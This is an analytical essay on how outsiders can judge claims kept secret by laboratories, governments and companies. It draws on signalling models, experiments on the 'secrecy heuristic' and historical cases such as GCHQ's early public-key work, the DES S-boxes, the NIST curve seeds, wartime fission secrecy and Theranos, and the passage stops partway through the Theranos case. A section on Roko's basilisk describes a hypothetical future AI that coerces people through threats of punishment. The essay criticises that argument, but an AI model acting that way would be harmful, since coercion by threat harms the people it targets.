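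To help outsiders tell true claims from false ones, an act must be harder for groups whose claims are false, but secrecy is easier for them. A laboratory that withholds a great discovery gives up fame, prizes and perhaps a good deal of money, whereas one that withholds a worthless result gives up almost nothing. Outsiders can't see how much glory a secretive group had to sacrifice, though its supporters sometimes point to that sacrifice. Outsiders would learn more from an act that would hurt the group only if its claim were false.

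Grossman gives the example of a lawyer who can't easily prove his skill but can offer to charge $10,000 if he wins the case and only $1,000 if he loses. A bad lawyer gains less from this offer because he would usually collect the smaller fee. (Grossman distinguishes his argument from Spence's: his buyers assume the worst of any seller who offers less than a full warranty, while Spence's learn from the pattern across many sellers.) The lawyer's offer works only if he and the client can both see later whether he won. A laboratory whose research may stay secret indefinitely might never have an observable outcome on which to base such an offer.

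### Speakers who don't need to prove themselves

Very able people sometimes decline to prove their ability. Feltovich and colleagues call this countersignalling, and they explain it by adding high-productivity applicants, each worth 900, to their example. These applicants have good grades too, and there are as many of them as there are low-productivity applicants. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who recommends all high-productivity applicants, no low-productivity ones, and medium-productivity ones half the time.

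Suppose the employer expects only medium applicants to mention their grades. A medium applicant who mentions them gets 700. If he keeps quiet, the employer will take him for a high or a low applicant depending on what the boss says, and he gets 650 on average, so he mentions them. A high applicant knows that the boss will recommend him. He gets 900 if he keeps quiet but only 700 if he mentions his grades, because then he looks like a medium applicant. So the best and worst applicants both stay silent. In an experiment that Feltovich and colleagues ran in 1995, many subjects in the high role learned to countersignal when the other side had extra information like the boss's opinion, and almost none did when it was missing.

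A research group's admirers can argue that it is too good to need to publish. If a mathematician with three famous theorems says she has proved a fourth, many colleagues will believe her, while an unknown who makes the same claim will have to show the proof. But her colleagues believe her because of her earlier work. Her silence about the new proof adds little, since people with no theorems publish no proofs either.

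Countersignalling also fails if the outside information is too poor. In a second version of the example, the boss misjudges a quarter of the high applicants and a quarter of the low ones. High applicants who keep quiet can then expect 712.5, barely more than the 700 they would get by mentioning their grades. By the same arithmetic, if the boss misjudged 30 per cent of the high applicants, they could expect only 690 from keeping quiet and would do better to mention their grades. So even an excellent laboratory has no good reason to expect outsiders to take its silence as confidence if they can't reliably judge its past work.

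### Censorship and missing news

People also have to interpret silence when somebody else controls the news. *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) models a ruler who can suppress press reports and citizens who decide whether to revolt. When no report appears, citizens can't tell whether the press found nothing or the ruler censored a report, so they take the silence as a bad sign, though not as bad as the worst news. The ruler censors a report if it would make revolt more likely than silence would, by enough to justify the cost of censoring it.

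In a simple example, news is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers better for the ruler, and censorship is free. If the press discovers nine tenths of the news, the ruler suppresses everything below 24. The calculation is the same as for the apple sellers, because the press misses one piece of news in ten, just as one seller in ten had lost count. News at 40 is worse than average, but the ruler lets it through because citizens who heard nothing would assume something worse. If the press discovers only half the news, silence more often means that it found nothing, and the ruler can suppress everything below about 41. A stronger press therefore makes silence look worse, so the ruler censors less.

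Shadmehr and Bernhardt also found that, when censorship has a cost, the ruler would do better if he could commit to censoring slightly less than he is tempted to. For a report he is barely willing to suppress, the damage from publication equals the cost of suppression, so he loses nothing by allowing it. But if citizens know that he censors less, they think better of him when there is no news. Once censorship is costly enough, a further increase in its cost can help him, because it makes his restraint believable.

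The ruler in the model hides only bad news, so nobody takes silence as a sign of good news, but a laboratory's silence might conceal either its worst work or its best. A laboratory therefore has even more to gain than the ruler from a binding promise to publish its weak results. In the invented example, outsiders would credit a refusal with 95 points if they knew that the laboratory published everything below 90. But the laboratory would have to make the promise before it knew how its research would turn out, because once it had a weak result it would rather keep the option of hiding it. Outsiders would also need some way to confirm that the laboratory had kept its promise.

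### When reputation and exposure restrain bluffing

Bluffers may hold back if they expect people to find out. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises a 1981 model in which sellers keep their quality high because they expect to profit from future sales. The same motive can keep speakers honest. Verrecchia cites a 2000 model by Phillip Stocken in which a manager who reports to investors over several periods may tell them everything he knows for the sake of his reputation, but would not if he reported only once.

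The invented example gives a rough idea of how much exposure is needed to deter bluffing. Suppose a laboratory that bluffs loses 10 points on average because somebody may later expose it. Laboratories below about 26 still bluff, and the dangerous share of the silent group rises from 22 per cent to 28. If the expected loss is 50 points, only those below about 7 bluff, and the dangerous share rises to 59 per cent. Bluffing stops altogether only when the expected loss reaches 95 points, because each bluffer who gives up makes silence more respectable and so more tempting to the others.

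If outsiders expose only one bluff in ten, a laboratory they catch has to lose 500 points for the expected loss to reach 50. That is five times the most credit a result can earn. A group that depends on trust for all its future funding might lose that much. A founder who needs to raise money only once would not, and neither would a researcher who expects to change jobs before anyone can check. Verrecchia makes a similar point about managers, who may care more about today's share price than about the distant future because they may have left by then.

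Revealing a secret may not settle whether a speaker was bluffing either. If the secret turns out to be minor, the laboratory can say it honestly overrated its importance, and often this will be true. Verrecchia notes that researchers who assume managers report truthfully usually cite the threat of lawsuits and damaged careers. That makes sense for past earnings, which audited accounts can confirm, but the honesty of a statement about the future is harder to assess. "Publishing this would be dangerous" is such a statement, and it would be hard to sue anyone over it.

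Later exposure can help honest speakers as well. Feltovich and colleagues describe a 1991 model by Siew Hong Teoh and Chuan Yang Hwang in which strong companies hold back good news and wait for it to come out through other sources. They look bad at first, but weaker companies can't wait because they are under more pressure to prove themselves at once. A laboratory with a real discovery could wait as the strong companies do if it expected rivals to find the result within a few years, but waiting would not vindicate it if it expected to keep a dangerous result secret for good.

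## How people respond to secret and censored information

Milgrom's ideal buyer assumes the worst about anything a seller holds back. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether real people do the same. In their game, a sender learned a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The sender earned more when the receiver guessed a higher number, and the receiver earned more for guessing accurately. A receiver who assumed the worst would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

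Senders showed the good numbers and hid the bad ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about the hidden numbers. Suppose, for example, that receivers guess 2.5 whenever a sender is silent. Senders then do best to hide only 1s and 2s. These average 1.5, so receivers guess a full point too high. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they expected receivers to do, and on average the senders were right.

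The excess trust appeared when receivers lacked repeated feedback. Outsiders judging withheld research usually lack it too, because they may wait years to learn what one secret contained and may never learn about most of them. Their task is also harder than the receivers' because a laboratory may have an honourable reason for staying silent, which a sender hiding a 5 in the game could not have.

### The secrecy heuristic

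Telling people that information is secret, as a laboratory does when it announces secret research, can make the information look better. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, gave people identical information about foreign policy, describing it as secret to some and public to others. People rated it more highly when they thought it was secret. The researchers called this rule of thumb, inferring quality from secrecy, the secrecy heuristic.

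In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played advisers to the State Department and judged whether the United States should support four foreign politicians, according to *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), a press account of the research. Each participant read one good fact and one bad fact about each politician. For example, a politician might have handled a border dispute well but appear to be a crook. The researchers told some participants that the bad facts were classified and the good ones widely known, and told the others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 5, support averaged 2.53 when the bad facts were secret and 3.01 when the good facts were, a difference of about an eighth of the scale's range.

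Every participant in that experiment weighed a secret fact against a public one, so the result shows only how much weight people gave one relative to the other. They may have trusted the secret fact more because it was secret, or they may have discounted the public one as something a government wanted them to hear.

For the second experiment, the researchers used two real policy papers from 1995 about whether the United States should try to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it (Roggeveen, 2013, *Want your report to be read and believed?*). Fifty-six undergraduates at the University of Colorado read both papers, and the researchers chose at random which one to describe as formerly classified. On an 11-point scale of quality, the students gave an average of 7.46 to papers they thought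 had been secret and 6.93 to papers they thought had always been public (Richey, 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). Richey reports that the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

The press account gives separate figures for the National Security Council's paper, which averaged 8 with the secret label and 6.89 without it. If the two groups of students were equally large, the two sources' figures together imply that the State Department's paper averaged about 6.9 when it was "secret" and 7.0 when it was "public", though neither source mentions this. The label would then have made no difference to that paper, and the whole effect would have come from the National Security Council's. Perhaps students were more impressed by secrecy from a body whose name suggests that it deals in secrets, but that guess fits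 poorly with a heuristic that makes any information look better.

The third experiment used only one document, a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some people that the memo had been secret and others that it had always been public, and told everyone that the council had used it to make decisions. According to the researchers' account, which Schneier (2013) quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. They also judged the council's actions to be wiser. Richey gives a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of the information and ratings of the decisions. A correlation of that size, at the significance level she reports, implies only about 50 participants.

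This experiment is the most relevant to withheld research because it suggests that secrecy can improve the reputation of the people who hold the secret as well as that of the document. An outsider who assumes that a laboratory has excellent private information may then approve of whatever it does next. But all three experiments came from one team, and the known sample sizes were small, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

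### Is it a mistake to trust secret documents more?

The researchers wrote in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that people "inflate" the value of information simply because it is secret. But the experiments don't establish that anyone valued the information too highly. Dick Heuer raised this point in a comment on Richey's article, asking what basis there was for saying that a classified report is less likely to be accurate than a newspaper's account of the same event. He argued that without evidence of that, nobody should call a preference for classified reports a bias.

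Several of Schneier's readers defended the participants too. Nicholas Bohm pointed out that governments keep the minutes of high-level meetings secret so that people will speak frankly, which makes it reasonable to expect more frankness from a once-secret document. Nicholas Weaver added that the writer of a secret document can use every source that the writer of a public one can, plus secret sources. The experimenters had assigned the labels at random, so the labels carried no information, but the participants couldn't have known that.

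The participants had also read the papers, though, and could judge the reasoning for themselves. A secret source might make a factual claim more reliable, but it can't make an invalid argument valid. It would therefore be reasonable for the label to raise people's trust in the facts but have little effect on their opinion of the logic. The researchers say that most people in the second experiment thought the "classified" paper was both more accurate and better reasoned, so some of their higher opinion of its reasoning seems to be a mistake.

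Travers and colleagues suggested three reasons why people might have acquired the habit. As Richey summarises them, secret information is sometimes better, people's own secrets tend to be interesting, and governments treat secrets as valuable. A stock tip is an example of the first. It can be worth a great deal while few people have it, but once everyone knows, it is worth nothing to a trader, even though it is just as true. A mathematical proof is equally correct however many people have it. Someone who judges a secret theorem as they would a stock tip is confusing the advantage of exclusive knowledge with the likelihood that the theorem is true.

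Another of Richey's commenters observed that secrecy stops being a useful guide to quality if officials classify too much, for instance by "erring on the side of caution". The same happens when a laboratory sets a low threshold for withholding results.

### When secrecy costs support

The researchers extended their argument from documents to whole programmes. A 2013 poll had found that most Americans thought it acceptable for the National Security Agency to track phone activity to investigate terrorism. The researchers proposed that the tracking programme's secrecy might itself lead people to assume that it gathered valuable information.

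Later experiments make that harder to believe. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, surveyed three samples of about 1,000 American adults each. Respondents read about two imaginary crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The government told the public what it was doing in one crisis and kept its operation completely secret in the other. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, both before and after learning whether the operation had worked.

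In the first sample, secrecy lowered approval by 0.60 points before people knew the outcome and by 0.16 afterwards. Success raised approval by 1.20. In another version, military experts agreed that secrecy would make no difference to the outcome, but the government kept the operation secret anyway. Secrecy then lowered approval by 0.89 points before people knew the outcome and by 0.55 afterwards. Myrick repeated the first experiment on a fourth sample, asking for approval only once, after describing the outcome. The effect of secrecy was even smaller.

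People may well dislike having information kept from them and still admire secret information. Myrick's respondents judged a government that had hidden something from people like them, whereas the Colorado students read papers that had since been released. Someone who hears about a withheld result is closer to Myrick's respondents, because the result is still being kept from them. Her results suggest that they will mind the secrecy less if they see a purpose in it, and much less if the work turns out well. But outsiders may never see the outcome of a withheld result, so they may lack the information that mattered most to Myrick's respondents.

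People can also respond to a hint that a secret policy is succeeding. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) examines "quasi-secrecy", the selective release of foreign policy secrets, for example by anonymous officials. In two survey experiments on nationally representative samples, messages from anonymous officials raised support for covert action more than messages from named officials did, because people inferred from the anonymous messages that the policy was succeeding. The political leanings of the source and the audience did not explain the effect.

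This experiment resembles a withheld claim more closely than the others do, because an insider tells outsiders a little about something they can't examine. In these results, people tend to find the message reassuring even though nobody will sign it, perhaps because anonymity suggests that the official really is close to the secret.

### Censorship

In the experiments so far, the people who held a secret had usually decided to keep it themselves, whereas a censor stops someone else from speaking. In the 1970s, psychologists led by Stephen Worchel studied how censorship affects an audience. Worchel and Arnold (1973) led students to expect a speech and then told some of them that it had been censored. These students wanted to hear the speech more, and their opinions moved towards its position without their hearing it. Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) then varied the characteristics of both the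 censor and the message.

Worchel and his colleagues drew on Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, which holds that people want to do something more when they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to do it. On this account, a student moves towards the censored position partly to resist the censor. The student might also reason that nobody would bother to suppress a weak speech. Both processes would produce the same shift in opinion, but only in the second is the student treating censorship as evidence. Censorship is poor evidence of truth, because censors also suppress false rumours, insults and nonsense.

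Hiding part of a document can have a similar effect. In two experiments, Brendan Nyhan and his students showed people official documents that rebutted a well-known conspiracy theory. The unredacted documents reliably reduced belief in the theory, while the same documents with apparent redactions reduced it less or not at all. Nyhan (2016) compares this with the "28 pages" about possible Saudi links to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which the US government withheld for years, feeding claims of a cover-up. He argues that missing information can create that impression even when there is nothing to cover up.

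Secrecy made the Colorado students trust an official paper more and Nyhan's participants trust one less. The students may have assumed that a classified paper had better sources, while Nyhan's participants may have assumed that the black bars covered something damaging to the official account. If readers fill gaps with what they already suspect, a laboratory's admirers and critics will each see the same refusal to publish as proof that they were right.

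Worchel's results apply much better when a moderator deletes someone else's post than when a laboratory withholds its own work. The laboratory is both speaker and censor, so a listener who resents the censor has no separate speaker to side with.

### Status from secrets

Secrecy can also change how people regard the person who has the secret. Simmel, who warned against assuming that whatever is secret is important, thought that a secret gives its owner an exceptional position, and that its attraction is largely independent of its content. He noticed that children boast of knowing something others don't, even when they have made it up, a bluff that is easy to make and works because nobody can check it.

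He also thought that people exaggerate what they don't know in their imagination, and so give it more attention than they would give an open fact. This may explain why an announced secret attracts more discussion than a mediocre paper would. People who have only heard of a secret can keep imagining more about it because they have no paper to show them its limits.

A recent study of an online forum found adults behaving much like Simmel's children. *Secrets confer status online* (Swedish Defence University, 2026) describes psychologist David Bergman's analysis of a long discussion about an alleged secret bunker for the Swedish government. The 20 most active participants wrote almost half of the posts. People gained status by hinting that they knew more than they could say, referring to private messages and making it clear who was in the know. The discussion could go on for a long time without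 a conclusion, because revealing everything would have destroyed both the secret and the value of knowing it.

Bergman found that forum members gained status by claiming access to the secret, whether or not they had it. Other members could not tell which claims were true, and the more valuable they thought the information was, the stronger the incentive not to reveal it. A research group that gains standing from its private results has the same incentive, even if it is entirely honest, because people might find a published result ordinary.

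### From foreign policy papers to technical claims

None of these experiments used a scientific or mathematical claim, and there are good reasons not to apply their numbers to one. The Colorado students had the documents in front of them, but outsiders who hear about a secret result have nothing to read. Secrecy might influence outsiders more, because they have no content to judge, or less, because they may wonder whether the result exists.

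Who applies the label also differs. When a government classifies a document, officials apply a rule, however badly, and the author usually can't classify it just to impress readers. A laboratory that calls its own result too dangerous to share makes that judgment itself. A careful reader should give the laboratory's label less weight than an official classification, but nobody has tested whether readers do.

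Expertise should also matter. Petréa Mitchell, a reader of Schneier's who had read the full paper, noted that the researchers deliberately chose obscure topics because they assumed people would already have opinions about familiar ones. Most people know as little about lattices or decision theory as the students knew about Peru's air force, so a secrecy heuristic could easily influence how the general public, and perhaps many donors and legislators, respond to a technical secret. Specialists have less need for a rule of thumb because they can ask whether the claimed result is plausible given what is already known in the field. But they can often imagine in detail what the secret might be, and may then credit the laboratory with their own ideas.

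The experiments therefore give outsiders a reason to be wary when a technical secret impresses them, but they don't show how much to correct for the effect. Anyone who feels more confident in a claim after learning that it is secret can ask whether it would have seemed as good in an ordinary paper by the same people.

### The deleted post on LessWrong

In July 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted a post from LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI that he had founded the year before. In it, a user called Roko had argued that a future superintelligent AI, even one built to do as much good as possible, might punish people who had foreseen it and failed to help create it. The prospect of punishment would push such people to help now, so the AI would arrive sooner and save more lives. People who had never thought of the threat couldn't be moved by it, so the AI would have no reason to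 punish them. On this argument, reading the post could put someone in danger. The argument later became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills people who look at it.

The argument depended on a kind of decision theory that Yudkowsky had been developing, in which agents can influence each other by predicting each other's choices, even without communicating. The argument has serious gaps. By the time the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources and could not change what they had done. The argument works only if the AI would carry out the threat anyway and people in the past predicted this well enough to be influenced by it. Someone who firmly ignores all such threats gives the AI no reason to make them. There are also many possible AIs, which might reward or punish quite different things.

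Yudkowsky angrily rebuked Roko in a comment, removed the post and banned discussion of it, a ban that lasted until 2015. Some readers took this to mean that the argument was sound, or at least that someone who understood the theory was afraid it might be. Many people outside the site concluded that Yudkowsky and his readers believed in the basilisk, and journalists told the story that way. The ban also made the post famous. Like Worchel's students, people wanted to read what had been censored, and copies were easy to find.

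Yudkowsky explained his reasons at length in 2014. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko was right. He had been shocked that Roko thought he had found an idea that would harm anyone who read it, and had promptly published it. He also thought the post was close to a large class of possible hazards that, however implausible, offered "no potential benefit to anyone". He admitted that he should have made clear at the time that his anger didn't mean he agreed with the argument.

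The deleter's later explanation is not conclusive, since someone who had been frightened by the argument might deny it afterwards. But he describes a rule that would have led him to delete the post whether the argument was right or wrong. Under that rule, if publishing an idea does no good, even a tiny chance of harm justifies removing it. Some readers had also found the post distressing, and an argument can distress people even if it is unsound.

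A moderator who deletes posts this readily is like a laboratory that withholds nearly everything, so the deletion is better evidence of the moderator's caution than of how a future AI would behave. A reader who thought Roko's argument almost certainly unsound before the deletion should still have thought so afterwards.

Readers who had a copy of the post could examine the argument and didn't need to interpret the deletion. The readers most afraid that the post was dangerous avoided it, so they had only the moderator's reaction to go on and were the least able to find out that the argument was weak.

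## Secret claims that were later tested

Unlike Roko's post, many secrets stayed hidden for years until declassification, rediscovery, lawsuits or detective work revealed them. People could then compare what outsiders had believed with the facts.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. In public-key cryptography, the receiver gives everyone a key for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published this idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the best-known version, RSA, the next year. In December 1997, GCHQ revealed that three of its staff had found the same methods several years before the published work.

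The idea came from James Ellis. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of keys. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure messages needed some shared secret. Then he learned of a wartime report on a telephone system in which the receiver adds noise to the line to drown out the speaker and subtracts it afterwards. An eavesdropper who knows everything about the system still can't make out the speech, because the receiver takes part in the encryption. In bed one night, Ellis worked out that written messages could be protected in a similar way, at least in theory, using tables far too big to build. He wrote up the proof in 1970.

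Clifford Cocks made the idea practical in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973). The receiver multiplies two prime numbers and sends out the product, $N$. The sender raises the message to the power $N$, divides by $N$ and sends back the remainder. If the primes are 5 and 7, $N$ is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The receiver uses the primes to work out two smaller powers, here 5 and 3. Dividing $18^5$ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, as does dividing $18^3$ by 5, and 2 is the only number below 35 that fits both results. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover very large primes from $N$. RSA is the same method, except that the receiver can choose a power other than $N$. Two months later, Malcolm Williamson described a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974), and he afterwards found a simpler one almost identical to Diffie and Hellman's.

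For years outsiders had only hints of this. Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, claimed that the secret world had public-key methods first but offered no support, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. The claim looked self-serving because the NSA was then trying to restrict the academics' work. Diffie met Ellis in 1982, but Ellis told him only that "you did more with it than we did", as The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* recounts.

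When the papers came out, nobody needed to check the mathematics, because RSA was already in wide use. Only the dates were in doubt, and outsiders had little more than GCHQ's word for them. But Ellis had conceded that GCHQ had not thought of another early public-key scheme, based on the knapsack problem, before outsiders did, which someone inventing a history would have had little reason to admit. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, reported that experts thought the claims valid, and Diffie accepted them too.

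Schneier also argued that GCHQ never understood what it had discovered. Soldiers get their keys through the chain of command and rarely need to write securely to strangers, so the agency did not see public-key methods as a solution to key management and did not think of digital signatures. Ellis's account contradicts part of this, since it begins with the problem of managing keys, but he wrote it in 1987, when the uses of these methods were well known. GCHQ's secret discovery was real and correct, but it became important mostly because of the people who made it independently.

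Secrecy also lasted much longer than any danger from disclosure. According to the agency's introduction, quoted in *UK spooks invent RSA, DH in 1973* (1997), everything technical in Ellis's history was already public when he wrote it, but his employers gave it a low classification and kept it internal for another ten years. An outsider who learned in 1990 that GCHQ held a secret paper on public-key cryptography would have been wrong to expect anything new in it.

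### Two suspected backdoors

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. In particular, IBM did not explain how it had chosen the entries in the cipher's eight S-boxes, tables that each turn six bits into four. The NSA had advised IBM, so many people suspected that the tables hid a trap door, a weakness that only the agency could exploit.

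Don Coppersmith, a member of the DES design team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis and chose the cipher's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its reasons secret because publishing them would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers.

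In this attack, the codebreaker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the secret key into a message by flipping a message bit wherever the key bit is 1. This flips the same places in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same whatever the key is. The S-boxes then change the difference, but some changes are much more likely than others. In one S-box, a certain input difference leads to the same output difference for 8 of the 32 possible pairs. By chaining likely changes together, the codebreaker can predict the difference between the two encrypted messages, and learns something about the key when a prediction is correct.

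IBM's rules limited each output difference to at most 8 pairs in 32, a chance of one in four. Other rules made differences spread to an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes in each round of encryption. If the S-boxes behaved independently, a pattern covering 12 rounds would hold for fewer than one pair in 300 billion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who rediscovered the attack, estimated that breaking DES with it would take about 160 trillion chosen messages.

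Outsiders worked out much of what IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis before IBM confirmed it. Shamir demonstrated the attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without revealing the method, and he and Biham soon published it. Researchers could then test DES's S-boxes, which resisted the attack far better than random ones would have. An encyclopedia article preserved by SolarSPELL says this strongly suggested that IBM had known about the attack in the 1970s. Biham and Shamir added a note to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* saying that Coppersmith had revealed that his team knew of the attack shortly before the book went to press, after 18 years of secrecy.

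Coppersmith was defending his own design and admitted to strong opinions about it, but anyone can check his rules against the published tables. The rules don't exclude every possible trap door, though no one has found one in decades of attacks. DES became insecure because its key had only 56 bits, which was public knowledge from the start. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a key by trial and error in less than three days. The designers also didn't know everything, since the S-boxes are much less resistant to another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993.

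People had a similar suspicion about the elliptic curves that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2000 and that now secure much of the web. Each curve has the form $y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$, with arithmetic on remainders after division by a large prime. The number $b$ came from putting a "seed" through a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the only way to get a desired kind of output is to try many inputs. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining them. If it secretly knew that some curves were weak, it could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve.

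*Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) reports that concern about the curves grew after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013. The next year, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas of the NSA where the curves' seeds came from. Solinas replied that he had hashed a humorous English sentence and could no longer remember it. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could find the seeds' origin. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) says that a true conspiracy theorist would be certain that nobody could find such a sentence.

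In October 2026 a team from Anthropic showed that the seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock, and not from a sentence. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure to verify it. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, dates from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Solinas had acted in good faith but misremembered what he did. Anyone who tested his story by hashing millions of jokes would have found no match and might have concluded that he was lying.

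The discovery also limits what the NSA could have done. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves, which required about $2^{70}$ possible seeds to choose from. 1997 and 1998 contained about 63 million seconds. Even if the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each, it would have had about a billion choices, or $2^{30}$, which is too few by a factor of about a trillion. The procedure produces roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the rest are missing. The allowance of 16 candidates is meant to account for these missing seeds.

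Suspicion of the NSA was reasonable in general, because it did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. But an outsider could have distinguished that case from the NIST curves without learning any secrets. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson had shown how whoever chose the generator's constants could predict its output. Nobody could identify a weakness in the NIST curves, so a backdoor there would have required the NSA to know of one that decades of public research had missed.

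### The missing fission papers

After the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, physicists wondered whether a splitting uranium nucleus would release enough neutrons to split others and start a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing, but he failed in 1939, partly because a French team led by Frédéric Joliot refused. The historian Spencer Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that, because of a news release, the French wrongly thought an American group had already announced their main result.

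Szilard had himself read too much into a secret that January. A secretary at Columbia University opened a telegram by mistake and found the words "Joliot's experiments secret". Szilard concluded that Joliot was working on fission and wrote to warn him about bombs. Joliot was working on fission by then, but he had not started when the telegram's addressee left Paris. The telegram was therefore probably about something else, and Szilard was right largely by luck.

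In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything published on the subject in the United States, without any government involvement. Physicists had already held back some crucial results. Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner had predicted that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. German scientists got the carbon measurement wrong and gave up on carbon, and Weart thinks that publishing the right value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The *Physical Review* printed Turner's paper in 1946.

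In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgii Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits on its own. Americans never responded to their paper. A colleague later recalled that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb, according to a passage from Herbert York's *The Advisors* quoted by JF Ptak Science Books. Flyorov then found that American journals were printing no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that there must be a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start one too, according to a review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

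Flyorov had good reason to infer from the silence that the Americans took the possibility of a bomb seriously, because the other explanations were weak. Fission had been among the most exciting subjects in physics, and many separate groups stopped publishing on it at about the same time. If the research had reached a dead end, some of them would have said so. Other war work could explain part of the gap, as it did in the Soviet Union, but American papers on fission had largely stopped more than a year before the United States entered the war. Flyorov could not tell from the silence whether a bomb would work.

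He may also have had more evidence than a gap in the journals, because the censorship was public knowledge, at least in the United States. American scientific bodies announced "voluntary censorship" of publications, and TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little new, nonsecret research to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

Flyorov's letter may not have made much difference. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), Holloway explains that a British report showing that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. The Soviets did nothing with it at first. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap because the spies' information was too good. Stalin ordered a project in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived about German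 research. Some Russian accounts give Flyorov's letters the decisive role. Flyorov was right without having seen any of the intelligence that Beria doubted.

### An accident report and a toxin

In October 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine people, including three civilian engineers whose widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Air Force refused, saying that the plane had been testing secret equipment and that releasing the report would harm national security. The trial judge offered to read it in private. The Air Force refused that too, and the widows won. In 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court reversed the ruling without looking at the report. The decision became the basis of the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the US government keep evidence out of court.

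In 2000 Judith Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found a declassified copy of the report. It described an engine fire and missing heat shields that should have been fitted to prevent one, but gave no details of the secret equipment. The families went back to court and alleged fraud. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have been worried about revealing how the B-29 itself worked. That is possible, but it is a far smaller secret than most people would have imagined in 1953. The equipment on board was secret, which made it easy to believe that the report must be sensitive too.

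Honest scientists can overestimate the importance of what they keep secret. In October 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of California's public health department reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in some 40 years, in a baby with botulism. They called it type H. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and tests suggested that the existing antitoxins would not work well against this one. Barash and Arnon therefore published their findings but withheld the genetic sequence until a treatment was available.

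Outsiders could read the laboratory results, but without the sequence or the bacteria they could not repeat the work. Once federal and other scientists could study the strain, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F, and that the standard antitoxin for type A neutralised it. The sequence is now public. The toxin was real and dangerous, as all botulinum toxins are, but there was no longer a reason to treat it as a special danger. The researchers had sincerely overestimated the threat, and withholding the data delayed the scientists who could correct the mistake.

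### Claims that brought in money

Theranos, a Californian company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip, but it kept the method a trade secret. By 2014 investors valued it at about $9 billion, and its board included former cabinet secretaries and generals. In February 2015 the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that he could find almost nothing about the technology in the scientific literature. He called this "stealth research". He complained that nobody outside the company could tell whether its claims were true, but he did not accuse it of fraud.

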